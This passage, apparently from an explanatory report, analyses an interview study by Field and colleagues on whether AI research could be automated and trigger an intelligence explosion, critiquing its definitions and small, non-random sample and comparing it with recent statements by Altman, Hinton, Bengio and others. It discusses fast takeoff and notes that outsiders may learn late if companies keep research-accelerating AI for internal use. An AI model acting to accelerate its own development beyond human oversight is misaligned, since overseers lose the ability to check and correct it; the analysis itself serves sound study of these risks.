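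The wording makes the answers hard to compare with the forecasts. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth." Exponential growth can continue at a steady rate, while "faster and better than the last time" describes acceleration. They also counted AI as automating research if it could "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, far less than replacing every human researcher. None of the planned questions asked how long an explosion would last, so the interviews can't support a takeoff in days or weeks over one that takes years.

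Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics replied that the companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Both could be right, since the people at these companies know the most about the latest systems and also have the most to gain from their success.

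The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they recruited through personal connections and recommendations. They found another seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, so participants had probably thought about an intelligence explosion more than most AI researchers. The interviews are more than a year old, and AI has taken over much more coding since then.

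More recent statements from prominent researchers and executives are stronger, but they are often about whether a takeoff has begun or could happen, not how fast it would be. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is compatible with a takeoff of any length. It adds that people still choose research goals and check the results. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark and their co-authors write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years. They are more cautious about the explosion itself, concluding that preliminary evidence suggests it is possible.

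People outside AI companies may find out late whether the conditions for a fast takeoff hold. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve AI that can speed up AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected them to release it.
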